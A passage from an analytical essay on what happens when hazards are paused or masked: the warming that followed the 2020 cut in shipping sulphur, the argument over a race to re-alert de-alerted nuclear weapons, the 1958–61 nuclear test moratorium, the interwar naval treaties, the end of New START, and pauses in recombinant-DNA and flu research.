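Most models suggest a much smaller effect. Jordan and Henry estimated an extra forcing of 0.139 watts per square metre in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1* (2024). *Lower shipping emissions may lead to higher global temperatures*, in Eos, puts the resulting warming in their simulations at just under 0.05°C. Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues compared 18 pairs of simulations with and without the cut in *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions*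 (2025). The warming for 2020–2040 averaged 0.03°C, ranging from −0.09 to 0.19°C, so they could not distinguish it from zero. The largest effect came around 2029, too late to explain the heat of 2023.

Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* that these models give similar results because they share a mistake. The models use fairly large sulphate particles for ship emissions, whereas measurements of exhaust show mostly small ones. At the smaller size, the same mass of sulphur makes at least ten times as many particles, which brighten clouds more. Correcting the size raised the forcing in their model from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31, and assuming that more of the sulphur leaves the ship as particles raised it to 0.41.

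The table compares the main forcing estimates. The warming column uses the rule of thumb above that half of the eventual warming arrives within ten years.

| Estimate | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Rough warming within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Henry | 0.14 | 0.06°C |
| Smith and colleagues, usual assumptions | 0.10 | 0.04°C |
| Smith and colleagues, revised assumptions | 0.19–0.41 | 0.08–0.17°C |
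| Hansen and colleagues | About 0.5 | 0.2°C |

Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025) inferred the highest figure from observations. Critics suspect that the figure includes cloud changes caused by warmer seas.

Satellite data give the higher estimates some support. *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation* (2025) reports 0.074 watts per square metre from three major shipping regions. Smith and colleagues note that those regions cover only about 4% of the Earth's surface, so the global figure should be larger. With the usual assumptions, their model underestimated the change in these regions by a factor of 4 to 40. Even with the highest setting, it produced only about half the observed change.

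However, in public reviews of the paper, two referees said its conclusions were overstated, one partly because they rest on a single model. A third, Robert Wood, was much more positive, but noted that observations from one shipping lane showed ships thinning the clouds, the opposite of the model's response. The true forcing is probably above 0.1, but it is hard to say by how much.

Even 0.5 would only just reach the extra 0.2°C per decade that Parker and Irvine use as a threshold for termination shock, so the case can't show what a large termination would do. Estimates still differ about fivefold six years after the masking ended, which shows how hard the stored hazard can be to measure. Ships produced only about 14% of human sulphur dioxide emissions before the rule. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite an estimate that particle pollution from all sources hides about 0.5°C of warming (range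 0.22 to 0.96°C), and governments are gradually releasing that warming as they clean up the air.

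## De-alerted nuclear weapons and the fear of a race to re-alert

Taking nuclear weapons off alert leaves the hazard in place, because the missiles and warheads still exist. Unlike masked warming, this hazard need not grow while the weapons are off alert. The feared rebound is a race between rivals to put their weapons back on alert in a crisis.

A weapon is on alert if its crew can launch it within minutes or, by broader definitions, hours. De-alerting is a reversible change that makes a launch take longer. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Governments had deployed 4,012 of them with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 ballistic missile warheads on high alert. Nearly all the alert warheads were Russian or American, with a smaller number in France and Britain. China and India have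 traditionally stored their warheads apart from their missiles, but SIPRI thinks both may now occasionally mount a few in peacetime. The total on alert doesn't seem to have fallen since Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) counted roughly 1,940 in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*.

American crews need about two minutes to launch land-based missiles after receiving an order and about twelve to launch from a submarine, according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Russian missiles could arrive in under 30 minutes. A president who wanted to launch the land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them would have at most twelve minutes to decide. Strategists call such a launch "launch on warning", and both the United States and Russia keep it as an option.

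The obvious danger of keeping nuclear weapons on alert is that leaders might launch them in response to a false alarm. In January 1995, Russia's early-warning system picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and aides brought President Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. If the weapons had been de-alerted, leaders could not have launched them before they knew whether the attack was real.

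### Ways to take a weapon off alert

The table combines estimates from Kristensen and McKinzie with two other studies. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), written for an American weapons laboratory, assesses the main de-alerting proposals. Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* recommends several of them.

| Change | Time to reverse | How the other side could check it |
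|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Minutes | No practical way |
| Disable a missile's power or guidance | Hours, or at most days | Inspect a sample, though a missile might have a hidden backup |
| Block silo doors, for example with rocks | At least hours per silo | Inspect a sample |
| Set a safety switch in each silo and leave a launch device off submarines | About 24 hours | Inspections, which would give modest confidence |
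| Unload bombers | A few days | Watch for reloading by satellite |
| Keep submarines out of range of their targets | A day or more of sailing | Ask a chosen submarine to surface |
| Store warheads near their missiles | Days to weeks | Inspect both missiles and warheads |
| Move warheads to central depots | Weeks to months | Count every warhead |

In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to aim missiles at the ocean, which barely counts as de-alerting. American commanders accepted the change because they could easily undo it.

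The time needed to put stored warheads back on missiles depends heavily on how many missiles a country wants to restore. Karas estimates that removing warheads delays the launch of a single missile by hours to days, but the launch of tens or hundreds by weeks to months. He also cites Blair's estimate that reloading the whole American land-based force would take years with the equipment then available. A government could therefore have a few weapons ready long before its force was fully restored, and a few might be enough if the other side had none.

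### How the race would start

Suppose two rivals have both put their warheads in storage, and fighting breaks out between their conventional forces. One government orders crews to put some warheads back on missiles as a precaution. The other sees trucks moving at the missile bases and can't tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so it starts re-alerting too. Each knows that whoever finishes first will briefly have usable weapons while the other has few or none. The side that finishes first may then strike, even if it never wanted a war, because its advantage will soon disappear and it fears an attack later.

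The Obama administration used this argument to reject lower alert rates in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy. It warned of "giving an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". Obama had promised during his campaign to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert".

*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) gives the fullest version of the objection. Ford, a former State Department official, compares re-alerting to the mobilisation of European armies in 1914. Germany's war plan depended on winning major battles before Russia's larger army was ready, so any power's decision to mobilise came close to a decision for war. De-alerted nuclear powers would face similar pressure to re-alert early in a crisis, when talks might still succeed. They might also compete in peacetime to find faster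 ways of re-alerting.

Inspections would not necessarily help. If inspectors can spot re-alerting quickly, Ford argues, the other side will quickly learn of it and follow. If they can't, each side has a reason to cheat by secretly keeping some weapons ready. In his worst case, both sides cheat and each thinks the other hasn't. One attacks what it believes is an unready opponent, which then launches the weapons it secretly kept ready.

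Deaile and Mauroni (2015) argue in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* that de-alerting would leave an attacker with far fewer targets to hit. They say an attacker would need more than 500 weapons to destroy America's 450 missile silos and 45 launch centres. If those missiles were off alert and submarines carried no usable warheads, an attacker could instead cripple the American force by hitting three bomber bases and two submarine bases. This assumes that the attacker has kept its own weapons ready. The argument works best against storing warheads in a few depots. It is much weaker against setting a missile's safety switch, because the missile stays in its silo with its warhead attached and the attacker would still have to destroy the silo.

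### The race as a two-player game

A simple game shows when the fear of a race can cause one. Two countries, A and B, have de-alerted weapons and enter a crisis, and each secretly chooses whether to wait or re-alert. The values are invented, with 0 for a crisis that ends peacefully and −100 for the destruction of a country's cities. Each cell gives A's value, then B's.

| | B waits | B re-alerts |
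|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −50, −4 |
| A re-alerts | −4, −50 | −10, −10 |

If both re-alert, each loses 10 because war becomes more likely. A country that waits while the other re-alerts loses 50 because it is exposed to attack or blackmail. The country that re-alerts alone loses 4 because it has made the crisis worse for little benefit.

A does better by waiting if it expects B to wait (0 rather than −4), and by re-alerting if it expects B to re-alert (−10 rather than −50). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

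Let p be the probability A assigns to B re-alerting. Waiting gives A an average of −50p. Re-alerting gives −4(1 − p) − 10p, or −4 − 6p. Waiting is better only if 44p is less than 4, which means p is below about 9%. A modest suspicion that B is re-alerting can therefore start a race that neither side wants.

It would be worse still if a country gained from being the only one ready, for example because it could destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation. If the −4 became +5, re-alerting would be better whatever the other side did, so neither country would hold back.

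This changes if a country can detect the other's preparations. Suppose a country that waits has a 90% chance of noticing them in time to catch up, in which case both lose 10. The table shows the effects of detection and of weapons that would survive an attack.

| Version of the game | Waiting is best if suspicion is below |
|---|---|
| Basic game | 9% |
| Being the only one ready brings a gain of 5 | Never best |
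| Basic game with 90% detection | 70% |
| Gain of 5 with 90% detection | 68% |
| Survivable weapons cut the loss from being caught unready to 12 | 67% |
| Survivable weapons cut that loss to 10 | Always best |

Ford is right that good monitoring would speed up the response to re-alerting, but it would also remove much of the reason to re-alert. His concern is more convincing if observers regularly mistake maintenance for re-alerting, because better monitoring could then cause races as well as prevent them.

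The time each side needs to re-alert its weapons affects how long the side that starts second is exposed. That period equals the delay before it notices its rival re-alerting, plus its own re-alerting time, minus its rival's. If both sides need seven days and one notices after a day, it has six days to negotiate before its rival is ready and is then exposed for one day. If it needs fourteen days and its rival seven, it is exposed for eight. If both need only six hours but it still takes a day to notice, its rival will have been ready for 18 hours before it starts. Slow re-alerting therefore gives leaders more time only if they detect it before it is complete, and it works best if both sides are equally slow.

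### Would the winner strike?

A country could re-alert its missiles first and still have no good reason to attack. Kristensen and McKinzie imagine two countries that each have only ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. One attacks all ten of the other's silos, and each silo has a 5% chance of surviving. The chance of destroying them all is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one missile survives, and its ten warheads could hit ten cities.

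Kristensen and McKinzie call this an unacceptable risk, and it would be if the alternative were peace. A leader who thinks the other side is more than 40% likely to attack might still take it, because striking first would then seem to offer a better chance of survival. Ford gives the example of Japan in 1941. Its leaders knew that attacking the United States was dangerous, but they expected economic strangulation if they did nothing.

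The number of weapons that survive therefore matters more than which side re-alerts first. With 50 silos instead of ten, the chance that at least one missile survives is 92%. If a submarine with usable weapons is certain to survive, an attacker cannot escape retaliation by striking first, however frightened it is.

These calculations assume that silos survive or fail independently and that somebody can still order a launch. According to Ford, Blair has long argued that command systems may be more vulnerable than the weapons. If an attack destroys the links between leaders and launch crews, surviving missiles may be useless.

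### Is the race a straw man?

Blair replies that the danger already exists. He argues that today's forces are prone to "break-neck re-alerting" in a crisis, because both countries plan to raise the readiness of weapons that are normally off alert. The United States would send more submarines to sea, load its bombers and disperse them to other bases. Russia would move mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Either country might see the other's preparations as a sign of attack.

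Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man" partly for this reason. They would much rather have a race that takes three months than one that takes three hours. Karas makes a similar point with an analogy to two gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeeper. The gunslingers can still fetch their guns and fight, but they have time to calm down on the way.

This shows that keeping weapons on alert doesn't prevent a race, but it doesn't show that a race between fully de-alerted forces would be equally safe. At present, a country that falls behind still has hundreds of warheads ready to launch, so being second does it little harm. This is close to the version of the game in which waiting is always best. Ford points out that Blair himself has described alert forces already in place as a source of stability during a crisis.

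The better reply is that enough weapons could survive to deter an attack even if none were on alert. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that if a surprise attack had struck the forces of 2012 with every weapon off alert, about 88 American and 37 Russian warheads in silos would be expected to survive. When they used a US Defense Department program to model 37 Russian warheads hitting American cities, it estimated more than 115 million casualties. It is hard to imagine a political gain that would justify that risk.

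However, the calculation counts warheads in surviving silos, so it fits a safety switch or blocked door much better than a scheme that removes the warheads and leaves unarmed missiles in the silos. The victim would also have to re-alert its remaining weapons after a nuclear attack, possibly during further attacks.

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served at a research centre of the Russian General Staff, worked with Blair, McKinzie and others on a 2010 Foreign Affairs article that modelled how many warheads would survive a first strike at different points during re-alerting. This is the right test, because a force that is safe both on and off alert might still be vulnerable in between. Yarynich presented the work at the United Nations that October. Its main conclusion, according to Kristensen's *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*, was that both countries could greatly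 reduce alert levels without creating a risk of instability in a crisis. This is good evidence that a stable arrangement is possible, but it doesn't mean that every arrangement would be stable.

Opponents have published much less analysis. Kristensen and McKinzie found that almost none of the studies they reviewed modelled the feared race, and that the few that did were apparently secret. The official conclusion may rest on good evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

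### Designing a safer way back

Blair proposes a reserve of about 500 warheads on each side that would take days to weeks to re-alert. On the American side, 225 silos would hold missiles without warheads, and 225 neighbouring silos would hold the warheads. Eleven submarines would each carry 11 unarmed missiles and store the warheads in 11 other tubes. The remaining warheads would be at bomber bases. An attacker would have to find the submarines and destroy hundreds of silos, so re-alerting a few days sooner than the other side would bring little advantage.

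Central depots are riskier because a handful of hidden weapons could destroy most of a country's arsenal. Blair would accept them only after several safeguards were in place:

- Inspectors can account for every warhead.
- All five of the long-established nuclear powers take part, and perhaps others.
- Governments have agreed a strict procedure for re-alerting.
- Limits on conventional forces prevent a country from using them to disrupt its rival's re-alerting.
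- The depots can withstand a small nuclear attack.

An agreed procedure that requires governments to announce re-alerting and do it at a fixed pace could help a great deal, because re-alerting as a precaution would look less like preparation for an attack. The procedure wouldn't stop a government determined to strike, but the race to re-alert is mainly a problem between governments that want to avoid a strike.

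Equal reversal times are hard to arrange because the two arsenals differ so much. When Karas compared them, the United States relied mostly on submarines far out at sea, while Russia kept most of its submarines in port and most of its mobile missiles in garrison. Removing warheads from submarines in port would hardly affect the American force on patrol, but it would leave many Russian weapons unable to launch or escape. The United States could keep its submarines out of range of their targets, but this wasn't practical for Russia because it sent few submarines to sea and kept those close to home. Ford cites a Russian view that combining equal times with inspections is an "almost insoluble task".

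Karas judged each method by its visibility, cost, effect on survival, reversal time and compatibility with arms-control talks. He found none that convincingly met all these criteria for weapons a country intended to keep. Several worked well for weapons already due for destruction, because nobody would need to race to restore them. His checks on missiles relied partly on treaty inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020, and the warhead limits they supported have since lapsed, so a new agreement would start with less trust and information.

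Taking missiles off alert in stages would reduce the risk of a mistake. Kristensen and McKinzie suggest starting with two thirds of America's land-based missiles and one older type of Russian missile. On their 2012 figures, this would cut American missiles on alert from 446 to 185 and Russian ones from 159 to 127. Each side would still have about 700 warheads ready. Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert* describes a plan from a commission of retired officers and other experts to start by taking 20% of both countries' forces off alert within a year. SecurityWeek reports that the commission also wanted a delay of 24 to 72 hours before any launch.

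A small first stage leaves so many weapons on alert that a dangerous race to re-alert is unlikely, but for the same reason it does little to prevent a launch after a false alarm. Later stages would do more to prevent such a launch but would also increase the risk of a race. Karas also warns that a partial measure can increase the danger if the weapons left on alert are the most vulnerable ones, since their owner would have even more reason to launch them quickly.

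### More time for which decision?

Ford argues that supporters and opponents of de-alerting both want leaders to have more time to decide, but worry about different moments. Supporters worry about the minutes between a warning and the expected impact, when a false alarm could start a war by accident, while opponents worry about the days or weeks before that, when a leader might have to choose between re-alerting and falling behind an adversary. De-alerting gives leaders more time after a warning but may force them to make a provocative decision earlier.

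Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how the rebound compares with keeping the weapons on alert. Suppose, for illustration, that alert weapons create a 0.1% chance each year of war through a false alarm, and that de-alerting removes it. If a severe crisis happens once every 20 years, de-alerting avoids about 2 percentage points of risk between crises. It is therefore harmful only if it adds more than that to the chance of nuclear war in each crisis.

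This comparison probably overstates the benefit of de-alerting, because leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. Karas points out that this is also when they are most likely to have put the weapons back on alert. De-alerting could therefore protect least when the danger is greatest, unless the extra time helps end the crisis first.

Ford would rather make launch on warning less tempting than make it impossible. He recommends command systems that can survive an attack, so that a president could wait and still retaliate. He also recommends missile defences that could stop a small or accidental launch. Stronger command systems seem useful whether or not weapons are on alert. Missile defences are more doubtful, because Russian officials already see them as a threat, and a country that fears losing its ability to retaliate has more reason to keep its missiles ready.

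Brown and Lewis suggest that a president could instead order the military to plan for retaliation days after an attack rather than within minutes. Some weapons would stay on alert, and there would be no physical change to reverse in a crisis, so a visible race would be less likely. But the other side could not confirm the new plans, so it might not relax its own forces in return.

### Alerts, stand-downs and crises since 1973

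In October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union might intervene on its own. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, as a signal to stay out. The Soviet Union did not match the nuclear alert, and the crisis eased within days. A rise in readiness therefore doesn't always start a race, but in this case both countries already had large forces on alert, so the Soviet Union could ignore the signal without leaving itself exposed.

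The main precedent for de-alerting came on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert. He also stood down missiles that were due for elimination and removed short-range nuclear weapons from ships. The Soviet Union announced similar steps on 5 October. Colin Powell, the top American military officer, had warned in 1989 that reloading ships' nuclear weapons during tension could send an exaggerated signal, but he carried out the 1991 order to remove them. NATO later reduced the readiness of its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe from minutes to weeks, and by 2002 to months.

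No race followed, and Kristensen and McKinzie take this as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. Ford considers the episode a weak precedent because the weapons were mostly surplus and both countries kept many land- and sea-based missiles on alert. The bombers are a partial exception, since the United States kept them in service and could have reloaded them within days.

That arrangement faced a modest test in February 2022, when Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty" three days after invading Ukraine. American officials said they saw no reason to change their alert level. This fits both accounts, because partial de-alerting lasted through a serious crisis, but the United States could leave its alert level unchanged because its other weapons were ready.

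India and Pakistan are closer to the situation that opponents of de-alerting fear, because both have long stored their warheads apart from missiles and aircraft. They fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, massed troops along their border in 2001–02 and exchanged air strikes in 2019. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton during the Kargil fighting, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for possible deployment. Pakistani leaders denied it. Neither country used nuclear weapons in any of these crises.

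In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases. On the last day, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then said no such meeting had taken place. There is no public evidence that either country began mounting warheads. But the fighting showed how quickly conventional strikes can reach bases that a country might need for re-alerting, the problem that led Blair to propose limits on conventional forces.

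The practice of keeping warheads separate from their delivery systems may be weakening. According to The Wire, SIPRI's 2026 figures list 12 deployed Indian warheads. A few ready weapons could reassure India that it would not be caught unprepared, or make Pakistan more anxious to prepare its own.

We can't tell from these crises whether separation helped. Fear of nuclear war, American diplomacy and limited war aims may have mattered more, and secrecy makes it difficult to know how far either country went. Four crises without nuclear use are also too few to rule out a high risk. If each crisis had a 50% chance of causing a disastrous race, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four did.

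No two nuclear powers have ever verifiably taken all their weapons off alert and then faced a severe crisis. The record of weapons on alert is longer, but it also leaves the risk of accidental nuclear war very uncertain. Even if that risk were 1% a year, there would be about a 55% chance of avoiding such a war for 60 years. We therefore can't tell from history whether de-alerting adds more danger during crises than it removes between them.

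## What followed past moratoria on weapons and research

Nuclear testing is the clearest example of a burst after a pause. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and in 1962 there were 178 tests worldwide, more than in any year before or since.

### How the test moratorium began and ended

Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American nuclear test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on Washington to do the same (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped, with treaty talks to start on 31 October.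 All three countries rushed to carry out extra tests before then.

The moratorium on nuclear testing had no treaty and no inspectors. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the American commitment lapsed at the end of 1959. After that, the United States promised only to give notice before testing, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pledged not to test unless Western countries did. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Treaty talks stalled over inspections, with American negotiators usually asking for about 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union usually offering three.

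The United States and the Soviet Union both kept their weapons laboratories open during the moratorium. At Los Alamos, physicists ran dozens of experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, to check that weapons would not go off by accident. Soviet preparations went further. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) concluded that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months before its leaders decided to resume testing, probably in late July 1961.

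Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who helped design the largest Soviet bomb, recall in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) that weapons designers began preparing new devices for testing about six weeks before the public announcement. Work on the largest bomb began in mid-July. It exploded over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic on 30 October with a yield of 50 megatons, about ten times that of all the explosives used in the Second World War.

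Khrushchev announced on 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing, and the first test came the next day. The United States responded with a small underground test two weeks later, but it didn't begin large tests in the atmosphere until April 1962.

President Kennedy blamed that lag on the moratorium. In his televised address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that "may or may not take place". He was justifying new tests, so he had a motive to exaggerate. Still, the Soviet government could prepare in secret and choose when to resume testing, while American laboratories had to wait for someone else to break the agreement.

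Pressure to resume testing had probably built up more in the Soviet Union, which was behind, than in the United States. In July 1961 the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, a group of scientists advising Kennedy, reported that the United States would stay ahead for some time if neither side tested. The panel found no proposed American test so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical, but it judged that the state of Soviet technology gave the Soviet Union a strong incentive to test.

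### Did the burst make up for the missed tests?

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests in each year.

| Country | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 9 | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| Britain | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
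| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 33 | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

The burst clearly raised the peak. The 1962 total was 53% above the 1958 total, which had itself been a record.

The moratorium's effect on the cumulative total depends on how many tests the three countries would have run without it. The 1958 rate is too high a baseline because the rush to test before the deadline pulled some tests forward from 1959. One American series that autumn, Hardtack II, accounted for 37 of the year's 116 tests.

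The next table compares three possible baselines with the 246 tests that the three countries carried out between 1959 and 1962. The last column shows how much later the countries reached 246 tests than they would have at the assumed rate, as a share of the moratorium's 34 months.

| Assumed tests per year | Expected total, 1959–62 | Actual total | Retained delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 (the 1957 rate) | 220 | 246 | −17% |
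| 79 (1958 without Hardtack II) | 316 | 246 | 31% |
| 116 (the 1958 rate) | 464 | 246 | 66% |

The lowest baseline seems too low, because testing had been growing fast, from 33 tests in 1956 to 55 in 1957. So the moratorium probably reduced the total number of tests through 1962, perhaps by a quarter to a half.

The United States accounted for nearly all of that reduction. The Soviet Union ran 138 tests from 1959 to 1962, and at its 1958 rate it would have run 136. It caught up within 16 months of resuming tests. The United States ran 106 tests. At its 1958 rate it would have run 308, or 160 if that rate excludes Hardtack II.

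The moratorium looks worse if we count explosive power instead of explosions. A United Nations report, *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, lists 1962, 1961 and 1958 as the years with the highest total yield from atmospheric tests, at about 170, 87 and 57 megatons. Four years at the 1958 rate would have produced about 228 megatons, but the burst of tests after the moratorium produced 257 in less than a year and a half. This looks like a real overshoot, because 1958 had been the most powerful year up to then.

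However, total yield overstates the extra harm, because fallout comes mainly from nuclear fission, which supplied only 3% of the energy of the 50-megaton bomb. Without that test, the burst of testing comes to about 207 megatons, slightly below the 1958 rate.

### Stored capability or rising tension?

The Soviet Union might have tested heavily in the autumn of 1961 even if it had never stopped testing. The Berlin crisis was the most dangerous in years, and according to the intelligence estimate, Soviet leaders decided to resume testing once they had political as well as military motives.

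The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, an American panel chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe, studied debris and other data from the Soviet tests. Three of the larger explosions seemed to be proof tests (trials of finished designs) of bombs first tried in 1958, and a fourth device closely resembled another 1958 bomb. At least two devices were modest improvements on 1958 designs, and three more left debris that differed markedly from the rest. The group later added that most of the simpler fission devices strongly resembled ones from 1957 and 1958.

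We would expect stored capability to include a backlog of older designs waiting to be tested. New designs are harder to classify. Some must have come from three years of calculations that nobody could check with an explosion, which is also a kind of stored capability. But the 50-megaton bomb was a response to the crisis, since designers began work on it only in July 1961. Adamsky and Smirnov say it never had any military use and was mainly meant to intimidate.

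Alliances also contributed to the resumption of nuclear testing. Richard Moore, who worked from government archives, writes in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that Britain resumed with great reluctance. Neither the British armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for tests. Ministers found it convenient to call testing a technical necessity, but their real reason was to support the United States, which wanted to use Britain's test site at Christmas Island. Britain tested only twice in 1962, fewer than in any year from 1956 to 1958.

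Later pauses make it easier to separate the two causes, because some ended when relations were improving. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own from August 1985 to February 1987, and France stopped from 1992 until September 1995.

| Pause | Tests in a year before the pause | Tests after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958–61 | 34 (1958) | 59 in the last four months of 1961, 79 in 1962 |
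| United States, 1958–61 | 77 (1958) | 10 in 1961, 96 in 1962 |
| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | 27 (1984) | 23 in 1987, 16 in 1988 |
| France, 1992–95 | 6 (1991) | 5 in 1995, 1 in 1996, then none |

Neither of the later pauses led to a burst of testing, even though both countries kept their weapons laboratories and had designs they wanted to test. The pauses differ in other ways. For instance, the 1985 one was shorter, and weapons technology was more mature by then. But the contrast suggests that stored capability was not enough to cause a burst. The Soviet Union used its backlog quickly in 1961 because it also had a strong reason to hurry.

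### The partial ban of 1963

The burst of testing helped bring about a more durable agreement. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a treaty but still couldn't agree on inspections. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where monitors could detect them from a distance. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in August 1963.

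The ban ended atmospheric testing by these three countries, though France and China carried on. It did much less to slow the development of weapons. The world averaged 63 tests a year over the next ten years, more than in 1957, and nearly all of them were underground. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty contributed to the arms race by making underground testing routine.

The harm from fallout fell permanently after the partial test ban, while work on weapons continued. The ban still let laboratories test underground. This is partly why no second burst of atmospheric tests followed, and it is also why the ban did so little to restrain the laboratories.

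### Battleships after 1936

In February 1922 the five main naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty. With a few exceptions, it stopped them from starting new battleships for ten years. It also limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and set total tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. A second treaty extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

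Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to resume building them. Japan started the *Yamato*, at nearly twice the old size limit, that November. Its designers had been working on the plans since 1934. As with Soviet test sites, the preparations began while the limits were still in force.

This doesn't mean the navies caught up. In 1922 the United States gave up 13 battleships and battlecruisers under construction, finishing two of the hulls as aircraft carriers. After the limits ended, it completed ten new battleships. It also built well over a hundred aircraft carriers, most of them small, but it did so because it was fighting a war across the Pacific.

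No treaty limited military aircraft, and British factories built about 1,100 of them in 1935 and nearly 8,000 in 1939. Governments that were expanding their unrestricted forces this quickly would surely have built more ships in the late 1930s even if no earlier treaty had limited ships.

The long holiday also reduced the capacity to build warships, though it did much less harm to the designers' plans. British shipyards closed, and firms that made armour and gun mountings shrank for lack of orders. When Britain rearmed, it ran so short of armour plate that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

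### Warheads after New START

The most recent limits to lapse are those of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. Russian officials said that month that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

Nobody outside the US and Russian governments can verify whether the two countries have deployed more nuclear warheads since the New START treaty expired in February 2026. They stopped exchanging detailed counts after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. SIPRI's latest count of deployed warheads is for January 2026, so it can't show a rebound.

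The United States and Russia have an unusually large stored capability. Both keep spare warheads in storage and have missiles that carry fewer than they could. In 2023 researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the two countries could roughly double their deployed arsenals without building new missiles. New START had led the US Navy to disable four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to modify the tubes so that they could hold missiles again, but barred anyone from committing the money before March 2026.

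Loading the extra warheads would take months or years, so this would be slower than the feared re-alerting race. If warhead numbers rise, it will be hard to blame the end of the treaty alone. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, Russia is at war in Ukraine, and many American strategists wanted more warheads for those reasons before the limits expired.

### Three pauses in biological research

Scientists have also paused their own work. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worried about creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. About seven months later, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk. The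 US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

Progress after the pause was rapid. Researchers made a human hormone in bacteria in 1977 and human insulin in 1978. But the technique was only about a year old when the pause began, so it had no established trend to return to. A new and very useful method would probably have spread quickly even without a pause. The experiments that had caused the most concern had to wait longest, because they needed special laboratories.

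The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, reported that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government then replaced it with an extra review of such projects before it would fund them.

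In October 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, the US government stopped funding a narrow form of gain-of-function research: experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The pause stopped 21 projects, although the NIH later let ten continue. It ended in December 2017, when a committee in the health department began to review the riskiest proposals. The committee approved two bird flu projects in 2018, from the two laboratories whose work had started the dispute over this research, and very few others in the next several years.

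Output doesn't seem to have jumped after either pause in flu research. Only a few laboratories could do the work, they depended on government grants, and each pause ended with more oversight than before. Nobody was rewarding them for making up lost time. This evidence is weaker than the tally of weapons tests because no comparable yearly count of flu experiments exists.

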